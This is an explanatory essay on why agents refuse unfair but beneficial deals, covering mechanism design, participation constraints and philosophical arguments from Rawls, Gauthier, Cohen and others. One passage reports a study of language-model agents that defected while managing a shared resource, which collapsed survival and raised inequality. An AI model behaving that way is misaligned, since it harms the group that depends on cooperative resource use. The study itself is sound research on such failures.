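# Unfair incentives and voluntary participation: why agents refuse deals that would benefit them

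## What reshaping incentives means, and what it means to refuse

Incentive reshaping means changing agents' payoffs with rewards, fines or transfers so that they choose differently. For example, congestion charges discourage people from driving in busy areas, and bottle deposits encourage them to return empties. Economists study this in mechanism design, the field concerned with which rules would lead self-interested people to a result the rule-maker wants. Computer scientists took up the same question when they began building systems out of many interacting programs. The obvious test of such a rule is whether agents cooperate under it. Whether they will accept the rule is a separate question, and it matters more when most of the gain from cooperating goes to someone else.

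The 2008 survey *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, by De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, defines an agent broadly as an entity in some environment that can act flexibly and on its own to meet its objectives. Agents here include people, robots and bidding software. An agent's payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves its objectives. The planner is the person, institution or learning program that sets the reshaped incentives. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates the planner's perspective, which aims at some notion of welfare for a whole population, from the individual's, which aims at one agent's own goals. A scheme that looks excellent to the planner can look poor to an agent inside it.

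### A game, a fine and a transfer

Take two agents, A and B, who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard small model of a social dilemma, a situation where everyone does better if all cooperate but each agent has a reason not to. If A cooperates, B gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If A defects, B gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B therefore defects either way. A reasons likewise, so both defect and get 1 each. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

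Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on planners that reward and punish learning agents, calls the two reasons to defect greed and fear. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the loss an agent avoids by defecting against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. If a planner wants an agent to cooperate whatever the other agent does, its rewards and punishments have to outweigh both.

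Suppose the planner fines every defector 3. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. Its last column adds a transfer, introduced below.

| A's choice, B's choice | Original game | With the fine | With the fine and a transfer t from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 + t, 3 − t |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | t, 2 − t |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 + t, −t |
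| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −2 + t, −2 − t |

If A cooperates, B now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If A defects, B gets 0 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is better for B in both cases, and by symmetry the same holds for A, so both cooperate and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 2 would have worked, since greed is the larger of the two temptations.

Agents can also change their incentives by sharing rewards, without fines or other punishment. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses contracts under which each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. With two agents, B's payoff becomes s times its own reward plus (1 − s) times A's. In the original game above, if A cooperates, B would then get 5s by defecting and still get 3 by cooperating, so cooperation is better for B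 once s falls below 0.6. If A defects, cooperation is better for B once s falls below 0.8. Each agent therefore has to accept a large stake in the other's results.

Now suppose B can decline the whole scheme. If B declines, the fine no longer applies and both agents play the original game, where each gets 1. That payoff is each agent's outside option, meaning what it gets if it does not take part. Cooperation yields 6 in total and the outside options add up to 2, so cooperating creates a surplus of 4. This assumes that the planner cannot fine an agent who has not joined. Governments often can, and where they do, participation is not voluntary in the sense used here.

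The planner then adds a rule that B pays A a lump sum t, whatever either of them does. Perhaps A paid to set up the scheme, or perhaps A merely has more influence. All of B's payoffs fall by t, as the last column shows. If A cooperates, B gets 3 − t by cooperating and 2 − t by defecting; if A defects, B gets −t by cooperating and −2 − t by defecting. Cooperating is still better for B, by the same margins as before. The scheme therefore remains incentive compatible for every value of t, meaning that each participant does best by acting as the rules intend.

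The value of t determines who gains. At t = 0, each agent gets 3, which is 2 more than its outside option. At t = 1.8, A gets 4.8 and B gets 1.2. B still gets more than its outside option, but only by 0.2, or 5% of the surplus. At t = 2.2, B gets 0.8 and would be better off outside. The participation constraint, also called individual rationality, requires that an agent expect at least its outside option from taking part. It fails for B when t exceeds 2.

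*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that, for a class of systems that change over time, with transfers that sum to zero, making agents cooperate is separate from dividing what they gain. Whether each agent ends up at least as well off as at the baseline depends only on the transfers made once the system has settled, and those transfers play no part in making the efficient outcome an equilibrium. If there is a surplus, any positive share of it, whether 5% or 0.05%, leaves an agent better off than before.

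A planner who looks only at totals has no reason to care about t, because the payoffs sum to 6 at t = 0, 1.8 and 2.2. The planner in Baumann's thesis maximises such a sum. Baumann notes elsewhere in the thesis that maximising the sum violates individual rationality in some cases, and the scheme at t = 2.2 is one of them.

### Exit, rejection and withholding

B can refuse by leaving a scheme that is already running (exit), turning down its terms before it starts (rejection), or staying in while holding back cooperation (withholding).

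In the example, B loses the same amount by exiting as by rejecting. At t = 1.8, exit lowers B's payoff by 0.2, from 1.2 to 1, and A's by 3.8, from 4.8 to 1. At t = 0, each would have lost 2. The more lopsided the division, the less the disadvantaged agent loses by refusing, and the more the other agent loses.

Models of evolving populations sometimes include exit as a strategy. De Jong and colleagues describe models of the public goods game, in which members of a group can pay into a common pot that is multiplied and divided equally. They compare the game to a mammoth hunt that anyone may skip to pick mushrooms. A mushroom picker eats worse than the hunters do when everyone contributes, but better than they do when everyone shirks. In these models, refusers displace defectors, cooperators displace refusers, and defectors displace cooperators, in a repeating cycle. When agents can also punish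 defectors by giving up some of their own payoff, the population spends most of its time cooperating, but if the refusers are removed, defectors take over. The option to leave can therefore protect cooperation as well as weaken it. However, the refusers in these models respond only to low payoffs, not to unequal ones.

Rejection is the easiest of the three to study because the agent is refusing explicit terms. Researchers study it in the laboratory with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing.

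Withholding is harder to identify. Under the scheme as described, B has no reason to defect openly. At t = 1.8, with A cooperating, B would get 0.2 after the fine, less than it would get by leaving. Withholding becomes attractive only when the planner might not notice. If the planner catches a defection with probability p, the expected fine is 3p, and B does better by cooperating with a cooperative A as long as 3 exceeds 5 − 3p, which means p above two thirds. This condition doesn't depend on the transfer t. A purely self-interested B that plays the game once will shirk below two thirds and cooperate above it, whether it keeps half the surplus or a twentieth. If agents shirk more as their share shrinks, with detection held fixed, then something besides their own immediate payoff is influencing them.

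Evidence on that point is mixed even within the study of artificial agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on dilemmas in which some agents face stronger temptations than others, cites earlier work in which disadvantaged agents defect more often than advantaged ones. It also cites a finding that agents with high rewards are less likely to cooperate. Both patterns can arise without any agent caring about fairness, since an agent that loses more or gains less by cooperating has a self-interested reason to cooperate less.

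A designer can see that an agent has rejected an offer or left, but not why. B may have left because it resented the split, or because its outside option rose unnoticed from 1 to 1.5. A rejection is at least tied to a particular offer at a particular time, while an exit may come months after the terms that provoked it. Agents who withhold cooperation stay in the scheme, and the designer often sees only a disappointing total, which bad luck or lack of skill could equally explain.

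### What would a fair share be?

A fairness standard is a rule for what each agent's share should be. In the running example, nearly all the well-known standards give t = 0, because A and B are in identical positions. Equal division does so trivially, as does the max-min rule, which makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over their outside options, here (2 + t)(2 − t) = 4 − t², which is 4 at t = 0 and falls to 0.76 at t = 1.8. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and the Shapley value gives each agent a share based on what it adds, on average, to the groups it might join. Both give A and B 3 each. Only the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum, does not determine t.

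The fairness standards no longer agree when the agents differ. Suppose A's outside option is 2 instead of 1 because it has better prospects elsewhere. Equal payoffs still mean 3 each, with no transfer. Equal gains over the outside options mean 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B, a transfer of 0.5 from B to A. If instead A does two thirds of the work and shares should follow contribution, A gets 4 and B gets 2, a transfer of 1. A transfer of 0.5 is therefore too large by the first standard, right by the second and too small by the third.

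Ordinary people do not seem to hold any one of these standards in pure form. De Jong and colleagues asked 50 faculty members and students to place a robot between two shelves in an imaginary vegetable shop so that all customers would be satisfied. Each customer had a 60% chance of wanting the item on shelf A, so parking the robot at A would minimise the average wait, while parking it in the middle would make both groups wait equally long. Of the 50, 45 put it somewhere between A and the middle. This gave the larger group an advantage, but a smaller one than minimising the average wait would have given them. This was one survey with nothing at stake, but it suggests that people can regard some inequality as fair when they see a reason for it. An experimenter who scores every unequal division as unfair will misread such people.

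Multi-agent research has not settled on a standard of fairness either. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) lists several in use, including envy-freeness (nobody would rather have another's share), max-min fairness, and the generalised Gini function, a weighted sum that counts the payoffs of the worse-off more heavily.

All of these standards judge the division itself, but others judge how the agents arrived at it. Cut-and-choose, where one party divides the cake and the other picks a piece, is a familiar example. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) argues that when every joint choice rewards a group's members differently, each agent should have an equal share of the decision-making power. By that standard, the problem with t = 1.8 may be that B had no say in it, and B would have less reason to complain if it had voted for the same transfer.

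### Three claims of different strength

"Unfair incentives undermine cooperation" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The minimal claim is that agents refuse deals that give them less than their outside option, as B does in the example at t = 2.2. This is almost true by definition for self-interested agents who know their alternatives. It has nothing to do with fairness, because B would refuse 0.8 even if A got less. Agents who stay in a deal when they would do better outside, whether from loyalty, habit or ignorance of the alternatives, could count against the claim.

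The refusal claim is that agents also refuse some deals that beat their outside option, because the shares are unfair. Here B turns down 1.2 and takes 1. To test this, a researcher needs to know the outside option, vary the share while holding everything else fixed, and rule out self-interested reasons for refusing, most importantly the hope of a better offer next time. If B expects many more rounds, it may give up 0.2 today to push t down tomorrow, even if it has no distaste for inequality. One-off, anonymous encounters therefore provide the cleanest evidence. If people still refuse in them, one possible explanation is inequity aversion, a dislike of getting less than others.

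The precondition claim, that cooperation cannot stay stable unless its terms are fair, is much stronger. One arrangement that stayed both unfair and stable would refute it, at least in its unqualified form. It could be false even if the refusal claim is true. Suppose every B refuses any share below 10% of the surplus. A planner who gives B 15% then has a stable scheme that is unfair by most standards. The planner might also replace each B who leaves with another who has worse alternatives.

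Two things make the precondition claim hard to test. If "fair" just means "acceptable to everyone involved", the claim is true by definition, so fairness has to be defined independently of the agents' willingness to stay. It is also easy to confuse cause and effect. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) compares groups of language-model agents managing a shared resource with and without uncooperative behaviour. With it, survival fell to zero for most of the models, and measures of inequality rose two- to sixfold. In these runs the uncooperative behaviour came first and produced both the collapse and the inequality, but someone who saw only the end state might conclude that the inequality caused the collapse.

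### How researchers have put the worry

Writers on multi-agent systems have raised this concern for years, usually cautiously. Dafoe and colleagues write that a perceived lack of fairness in how a group shares resources, awards or credit may cause cooperative structures to break down. They support this with everyday cases, such as divorces, inheritances and the winding-up of partnerships, rather than measurements. Another of their cases, deciding how much effort to put into a group project, is about withholding effort. Because their claim is about perceived fairness, it implies that a fair division that looks unfair endangers cooperation as much as an unfair one does.

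De Jong and colleagues argue that designers of multi-agent systems typically assume perfectly rational, self-interested agents, whereas people care strongly about getting a fair share. They conclude that a system that ignores fairness may clash with what its users expect and miss its goals. This argument is about systems that include people. It also applies to a system made only of software if the software has learned or inherited the same dislike of unfair shares, which has to be checked for each system.

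They also argue that strict self-interest can serve agents badly. In the traveller's dilemma, two people separately state the value of lost luggage. Both receive the lower figure, with a $2 bonus for whoever named it and a $2 penalty for the other. Each does best to undercut the other slightly, and this reasoning leads both to claim $2, while real players name sums near the maximum of $100 and receive $90 or more. The game illustrates the argument well but has little bearing on unfair shares, since two players who both claim $2 are treated equally.

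Baumann sees the danger in disagreement about what fairness requires. One side may see exploitation where the other sees a fair and cooperative outcome, even when everyone can see all the payoffs. In the earlier case where A's outside option is 2, A wants 3.5 if it holds out for equal gains, and B wants 3 if it holds out for equal payoffs. Together they claim 6.5, but there is only 6 to divide. Both demands are fair by a reasonable standard, yet if neither side gives way, they lose a surplus of 3.

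These writers say that unfairness, or a quarrel over it, can break cooperation, but they leave open how often it does and at what share. None of them asserts the precondition claim, and De Jong and colleagues even say that researchers should check, for each kind of problem, whether adding fairness offers any benefit over a purely rational system.

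## The philosophical case that cooperation must be fair to last

Two philosophers come close to defending the precondition claim. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, argues that people cannot sincerely agree to terms they could not bear to keep. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, argues that self-interested agents do best by refusing agreements that give them much less than a fair share. Both write about the terms on which people live together in a society, not a single deal between A and B, but their reasons apply to smaller schemes too. Their critics reply that unfair terms can last a long time, and that people sometimes refuse fair ones.

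### Promises nobody could keep

Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, wealth or social position, or even the odds of ending up at the bottom. He calls this imagined situation the original position, and argues that people in it would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second includes the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. The main rival is the principle of average utility, which maximizes average well-being even if some people do badly as a result. The planner in the running example, who looks only at totals, is in effect following this principle.

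The choice in Rawls's original position is final, so nobody can reopen it after discovering that they are poor. To agree in good faith, each person must therefore have reason to believe that they could keep the agreement even if the worst happened. People may rationally take a gamble while planning to back out if it goes badly, but they cannot honestly promise to abide by a result they know they would not accept. Rawls concludes that people can agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose. He calls the burden of keeping a hard bargain the strains of commitment. The principle of average utility might require some people to give up their freedom for life because others would gain more, and he doubts that anyone could promise that in good faith. *The Strains of Commitment* notes that some readings treat this as the key to his whole argument against utilitarianism.

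Suppose, in the running example, that A and B have to settle t before a coin decides which of them pays it. At t = 2.2 the payer ends up with 0.8 and the other with 5.2. The average is 3, which each would get for certain at t = 0, so an agent that cares only about its expected payoff is indifferent between the two. But the payer could get 1 outside, so it will want to leave once the coin has landed. Both agents know this beforehand, so neither can honestly promise to stay. At t = 1.8 the argument is much weaker, because the payer gets 1.2, which is more than it would get outside, and can keep its promise unless resentment drives it away. The strains of commitment therefore support the minimal claim without further assumptions, but they support the refusal claim only if people find it hard to live with a small share of a deal that benefits them.

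Rawls grants that any principle may demand a large sacrifice from someone, and that people who profit from unjust institutions may find reform hard to accept. He says he would have to drop this argument if every available principle carried similar risks, but he claims that his two principles strain people less than the principle of average utility does. A cruder rule might strain people almost as little. If the planner guaranteed B at least 2, t could be anything up to 1, and B would have little reason to regret signing.

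He also argues that people come to support just terms over time. People, he says, tend to "love, cherish, and support whatever affirms their own good". When a society publicly arranges its inequalities so that everyone benefits, its members come to want to do their part. Under average utility, the less fortunate must accept worse prospects over a whole life because others gain more. They will do so willingly only if they identify strongly with those others, which he thinks is hard to bring about on a large scale. He adds that fair terms support people's self-respect, and that people who respect themselves and one another cooperate more effectively. He suggests that this might make the general standard of living higher under his principles than one would otherwise expect.

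This is close to the precondition claim, but it depends heavily on how Rawls defines stability. For him, a conception of justice is stable when people who see their society putting it into practice develop a matching sense of justice. A regime that survives because its police are efficient, or because the poor have no idea how the rich live, does not qualify, even if it lasts 300 years. The precondition claim is about whether cooperation continues at all, and his argument does not rule out cooperation that continues for bad reasons.

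### A measure of who gives up more

The agents in *Morals by agreement* know exactly who they are and care only about their own payoffs. Gauthier tries to show that they would agree on fair terms anyway. Each agent starts from what it would have without an agreement and claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the start. Since the two claims usually add up to more than there is, somebody has to give way. His measure of how much an agent gives way is its relative concession:

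relative concession = (best claim − actual share) / (best claim − starting point)

In the running example, each agent starts at 1 and cooperation yields 6 in total, so the most either agent can claim is 5, which leaves the other with 1. Gauthier's rule is to make the largest relative concession as small as possible, where an agent's relative concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up. With a transfer t from B to A, A gets 3 + t and concedes (5 − 3 − t) / (5 − 1), or (2 − t)/4, while B gets 3 − t and concedes (2 + t)/4. At t = 1.8, A concedes 5% and B concedes 95%. B's concession rises with t and A's falls, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at t = 0, where each agent gets 3 and concedes half.

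Gauthier defends this rule by arguing that no rational agent can expect another to make a bigger concession than it would be willing to make itself. An agent's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up, so minimizing the largest relative concession also maximizes the smallest fraction that any agent receives. Gauthier treats this as a standard of impartiality and concludes that rational bargaining and justice lead to the same outcome. With two agents, the rule gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

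An agreement to split equally still leaves each agent tempted to cheat. Gauthier distinguishes a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever benefits him most, from a constrained maximiser, who keeps fair agreements with others of the same kind. He argues that constrained maximisers do better if there are enough of them and they can recognise one another reasonably well.

The original game, without the fine, roughly illustrates what "enough" and "reasonably well" mean. Let a fraction r of the population be constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and get 3 each by cooperating; otherwise both defect and get 1. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other player for a constrained maximiser with probability q, cooperates, and gets 0 while the other gets 5; otherwise both defect and get 1. A constrained maximiser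 then expects 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q per meeting, and a straightforward one expects 1 + 4rq. The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than (1 + 3r)/(2r). If half the population is constrained, p must exceed 2.5 times q. If only a tenth is, p must exceed 6.5 times q.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that this argument works only for a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers, and fails when everyone else is choosing strategically too. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, separates the claim that it is rational to acquire a moral disposition from the claim that it is rational to act on it afterwards. An opponent can therefore accept that it is rational to become someone others trust, but deny that it is rational to cooperate once the other side has done so.

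### Does it pay to hold out for a fair share?

The argument so far supports keeping fair agreements. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, sets out the two possible attitudes Gauthier's agents could take to an agreement that is profitable but lopsided. An agent with narrow compliance takes part only if it gets at least a fair share (Gauthier's own version requires only nearly fair terms). An agent with broad compliance takes part in anything that beats no cooperation at all. B would accept an offer of 1.2 under broad compliance and refuse it under narrow compliance.

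Gauthier argues for refusing unfair deals by first imagining that everyone is broadly compliant, meaning willing to accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal. Some agents would then gain by demanding most of the benefits, since the others would accept whatever was left. Nobody can exploit narrowly compliant agents this way, because they accept only deals that are close to fair. If everyone were narrowly compliant, greedy demands would fail and everyone would get a decent share.

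Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman identified a flaw in this reasoning. If some agents refuse unfair terms, greed becomes less rewarding, which benefits everyone, including those who never refuse anything. But only the refusers lose what they would have gained from the deals they turn down. Koons models the objection as a three-player game in which each player chooses to be greedy (his word is "unjust"), narrow or broad. Greedy players cannot cooperate with each other or with narrow ones. The table gives one player's payoff from each choice, depending on what the other two choose.

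| The other two players | Greedy | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One greedy, one narrow | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| One greedy, one broad | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both narrow | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One narrow, one broad | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Both broad | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The broad column is never lower than the narrow one, and it is higher by 1 whenever a greedy player is present. If all three players are narrow, any of them can switch to broad compliance without losing anything, and a player who suspects that someone might turn greedy gains by switching. Once two have switched, the third gets 6 by turning greedy and 5 otherwise. So Gauthier's fair-minded population can break down even though nobody in it started out greedy.

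Koons repairs the argument by having narrow agents refuse to deal with broad ones as well. Under his "recursively narrow compliance", an agent joins a scheme only if its own share is fair and every partner has this same disposition. If one player changes from narrow to broad while the others stay narrow, its payoff now falls from 5 to 0, so the fair outcome is stable. This disposition is demanding because agents have to judge how a prospective partner would respond to unfair offers from other people, as well as how it will treat the agents themselves.

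The repair also leaves the unfair outcomes in place. The new game has four stable outcomes, and in three of them two greedy players take 4 each while one broad player gets 1. If that player alone held out for a fair share, it would get 0. Its position is much like B's at t = 1.8. Gauthier's argument can therefore show at most that cooperation among agents who insist on fairness can last. The precondition claim is stronger, because it implies that cooperation on unfair terms must eventually end.

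Stability also does not determine which terms count as fair. Koons describes two people who favour different standards. If they adopt the same one, the person it favours gets 3 and the other gets 2; if they insist on different ones, both get nothing. Either standard is stable once both adopt it. He expects societies to keep whichever standard they inherited, however arbitrary it looks from outside.

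### The weak may have good reason to accept

Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), calls theories like Gauthier's "justice as mutual advantage". He objects that their terms reflect the parties' bargaining power, so people with little or nothing to offer can claim little or nothing. He prefers a standard of impartiality, under which terms depend on what people could reasonably reject if power gave nobody an advantage.

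Suppose that in the running example A could get 4.5 on its own, while B could get only 1. Cooperation yields 6, so the surplus is 0.5, and Gauthier's rule gives A 4.75 and B 1.25. When both agents could get only 1 on their own, a payoff of 1.2 meant that B had made 95% of its possible concession. Now 1.25 is fair by the same rule, although B is barely better off than it would be alone. B also has no reason to refuse, because it would lose 0.25 and gain nothing.

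Gauthier's partial defence is that the starting point must exclude anything an agent gains by coercion. Without that condition, if A could use threats to cut B's outside option from 1 to 0, the rule would raise A's share from 3 to 3.5. Koons reconstructs the reasoning in a small game where both sides invest in force and get 2 each if shares depend on what each could extract by force. Otherwise, each gets 3. But he points out that a society could avoid this waste by estimating how people would fare in a fight, given their natural strength, without anyone preparing for one. The strong would still get more, and stability alone gives them no reason to give up that advantage.

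Power can also come from organisation. In another of Koons's examples, three people who can get nothing alone bargain separately and, under a version of Gauthier's rule, get 2 each. If two of them first form a bloc that could get 1 each without the third, the same rule gives them 3 each and the outsider 1.5. Koons calls this a model of the tyranny of the majority. He notes that some such arrangements survive only if the dominant group prevents outsiders from forming rival alliances by restricting what they can say and whom they can meet, and that this oppression takes resources to sustain. Unfair terms that rest on power may also need renegotiating when the power shifts, but so may any terms that rest on outside options, including fair ones.

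### A deal that benefits both sides and still wrongs one

If B is better off at 1.2 and accepts freely, it isn't obvious what B has to complain about. The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer made this puzzle central to the study of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain. Its examples of firms that one might accuse of exploitation include sweatshops that pay low wages and drug companies that run trials on poor people in the developing world. The workers and trial subjects may well prefer these deals to their other options.

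Suppose A has no duty to deal with B. If A walks away, B gets 1 and has no grievance against A. If A offers 1.2 instead, B gains. It seems odd that A could wrong B by making B better off than if A had done nothing.

Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer instead considers a transaction unfair if it divides the surplus differently from how a hypothetical competitive market would. A tow-truck driver who charges a stranded motorist twenty times the normal rate fails this test, even though the motorist is glad to pay. The test does not account for how well off the two parties are outside the transaction. Ruth Sample, another writer on exploitation, considers the test conservative.

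Wertheimer's test also protects people like B poorly, because a competitive market rewards whichever side is scarcer. If ten Bs compete for nine As, the Bs undercut one another to avoid being left out, until those who find a partner keep barely more than 1. If there is one more A than B, each B gets nearly 5. So a payoff of 1.2 could be fair or grossly unfair by this test, depending on how many other Bs are looking for a partner.

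Wertheimer also separated whether a deal is wrong from whether anyone should stop it. Blocking the deal at 1.2 leaves B with 1, so a rule against exploitation can harm the people it is meant to protect. All of this assumes that people regularly accept terms they could fairly resent, an assumption that is in tension with the precondition claim. If unfair deals always collapsed, little exploitation of this kind would last.

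### Refusal by the strong

Others besides B can also refuse. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) examines an argument for the British government's 1988 decision to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. In outline, the argument is that inequality is justified if it makes the worst-off better off, and that the worst-off benefit because talented people produce more when the top rate is 40%, so the government should not put the rate back up.

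Cohen asks what happens when the talented themselves present this argument to the poor. He compares them to a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he will not return this child unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may well decide to pay, but the kidnapper cannot justify his demand with this argument, because his own choice makes the second premise true. In the same way, the worst-off benefit from lower taxes only because the talented would choose to work less if taxes were higher.

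Suppose that A and B earn 3 each when A makes an ordinary effort, and 8 between them when A makes a full effort. Even at full effort, A's work is no more unpleasant than B's, but A will do it only for 4.5, which leaves B 3.5. A planner who follows the difference principle accepts these terms, because B gets 3.5 instead of 3. Cohen objects that B would have done better with an equal split of 4 each, which only A's unwillingness prevented. A's refusal to work for 4 is not evidence that equal pay was unfair. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) recounts a conversation in which Cohen agreed that the difference principle is a compromise with injustice rather than a principle of justice.

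Defenders of the principle can reply that Rawls meant it for the basic structure of society, and that people remain free to choose their work within that structure. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that A acts unjustly, but we still can't infer from a refusal that the terms are unfair, since people who are free to turn down work may do so for selfish reasons. This is a practical problem for anyone running an incentive scheme. A threat to leave looks like evidence that the terms are wrong whether it comes from a talented agent or a badly paid one, and giving in to the talented agent may make the badly paid one worse off.

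### What evidence could settle

Whether B will refuse 1.2, whether refusing is rational, and whether refusing is justified are separate questions. Parents who pay a ransom accept terms they would be justified in rejecting. Holding out for 4.5 may be rational for A but, if Cohen is right, unjustified. A purely self-interested B has no reason to refuse 1.2 from a stranger it will never meet again, but refusing would wrong nobody.

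Researchers can observe whether agents refuse deals. Observation also helps them judge whether refusing is rational, because that depends on what the agent wants and how others will respond. But it cannot establish which refusals are justified. For example, experiments show that many people reject low offers, but not whether they are right to do so.

Rawls says that he relies on general facts of moral psychology. According to his premise about the strains of commitment, people who agree to a gamble over roles and then draw the bad one will find the terms hard to keep. A researcher could let pairs agree on t before a coin decides who pays it, then measure how much the payers cheat when nobody can catch them. If payers cheated no more at t = 1.8 than at t = 0, that would count against the premise, at least for stakes of that size. His claim that fair terms build allegiance would need a longer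 study, because a short experiment could miss the effect. The study could follow groups with the same total income under different divisions and measure whether effort in the unequal groups fell over months.

Gauthier's argument for narrow compliance depends on whether other agents notice who refuses and improve their offers as a result. Compared with a known accepter who deals with the same partners, a known refuser must get terms good enough to make up for the deals it loses. Kraus and Coleman's objection implies that in a large population it usually won't, because one more refuser barely changes how many others are greedy. The result may be quite different when the same two agents meet repeatedly, since the refuser itself then benefits from any better offers its refusals bring.

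A researcher could test Barry's point by holding the offer to B at 1.2 and lowering B's outside option in steps from 1 to 0. If refusals became rare as the outside option fell, that would suggest that unfair terms can be stable as long as the people who receive them lack good alternatives. If many people still refused at 0, bargaining power would explain less than he supposed.

Cohen's main conclusion is moral, but the argument he attacks assumes that talented people would work less if they kept less of their pay, and economists can check whether this is true. If talented people would work just as hard, any threat to work less is a bluff, and a planner can reject it without making anyone at the bottom worse off.

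## Participation constraints in the design of rules

A and B in the running example know every payoff, as do Gauthier's bargainers, but a planner rarely does. It usually has to ask agents what a deal is worth to them, and they may lie. In mechanism design, a mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into a decision and a set of payments. Economists look for mechanisms that make honest reporting in each agent's interest and that every agent is willing to join. Each requirement is often easy to meet alone, but meeting both without outside money can be impossible, even when cooperation would benefit everyone and nobody cares about fairness.

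### When the agent may leave

Whether an agent is willing to join depends on what it knows when it decides. Agent i has a private value v_i (what the deal is worth to it), a payoff U_i under the scheme, and an outside option o_i. E[ ] is an average over what the agent doesn't know yet.

| Constraint | What the agent knows when it may leave | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Nothing yet, not even its own value | E[U_i] ≥ E[o_i] |
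| Interim | Its own value, but not the others' | E[U_i given v_i] ≥ o_i, for every v_i |
| Ex post | Everything | U_i ≥ o_i, for every combination of values |

Suppose B, whose outside option is 1, is thinking of joining a fishing crew. B has an even chance of turning out to be good at the work, and the season has an even chance of being good. A skilled B gets 6 in a good season and 2 in a bad one. An unskilled B gets 3 or 0. Before B knows anything, it expects 2.75, so the ex ante constraint holds. If B learns that it is unskilled, it still expects 1.5, so the interim constraint holds too. But if the season is also bad, B gets 0 and would have been better off not joining, so the ex post constraint fails. If an unskilled B got 1 instead of 3 in a good season, it would expect only 0.5 and would quit before the season began, although B's expected payoff at the outset would still be 2.25. In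 most mechanisms, the remaining uncertainty is about the other agents' values rather than a season.

An agent that gains in every case also gains on average, so a scheme that passes the ex post test also passes the other two. Which test matters depends on when agents can walk away. If a contract binds them from the first day, the ex ante constraint is enough. The coin toss at t = 2.2, which illustrated Rawls's strains of commitment, passes the ex ante test but fails the ex post one.

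### Two traders who keep their values secret

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one object and a single buyer, each of whom knows only their own value for the object. Suppose the two values are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Trade is efficient whenever the buyer's value is higher. The buyer's value is higher half the time, by 1/3 on average, so fully efficient trade is worth 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 in expectation. Myerson and Satterthwaite imposed the interim constraint, ruled out outside money, and proved that no mechanism can deliver the whole 1/6.

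The planner has to make honesty worthwhile for both traders. A buyer who values the object at 0.8 can claim to value it at 0.7 and get the same deal as an honest 0.7 buyer, plus an extra 0.1 whenever the trade goes through. To prevent this, the planner has to leave the 0.8 buyer better off than the 0.7 buyer by roughly 0.1 times the probability of trade. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. A buyer with value 0 will join only if their expected gain is at least 0, and adding up the small steps from there gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/2. Averaged over all buyers, that is 1/6. By the same reasoning, a seller with value v needs at least (1 − v)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The traders therefore need 1/3 in total, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

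Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. The best voluntary mechanism transfers the object only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Expected gains are 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. The traders miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, the ones with the smallest gains.

A simple bargaining game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had analysed earlier does this well. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with value 0.4 therefore asks for 0.52 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both. The deal fails because each trader pushes too far for a better price, but an observer might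 attribute the failure to wounded pride. Private information is thus a rival explanation whenever agents turn down a profitable deal, and anyone testing whether unfairness causes such refusals has to rule it out.

The impossibility holds for every bargaining procedure. A planner could replace any procedure with one that asks the traders for their values and then makes the moves they would have made themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite use this argument, called the revelation principle, to prove their result by studying only procedures in which traders report their values honestly.

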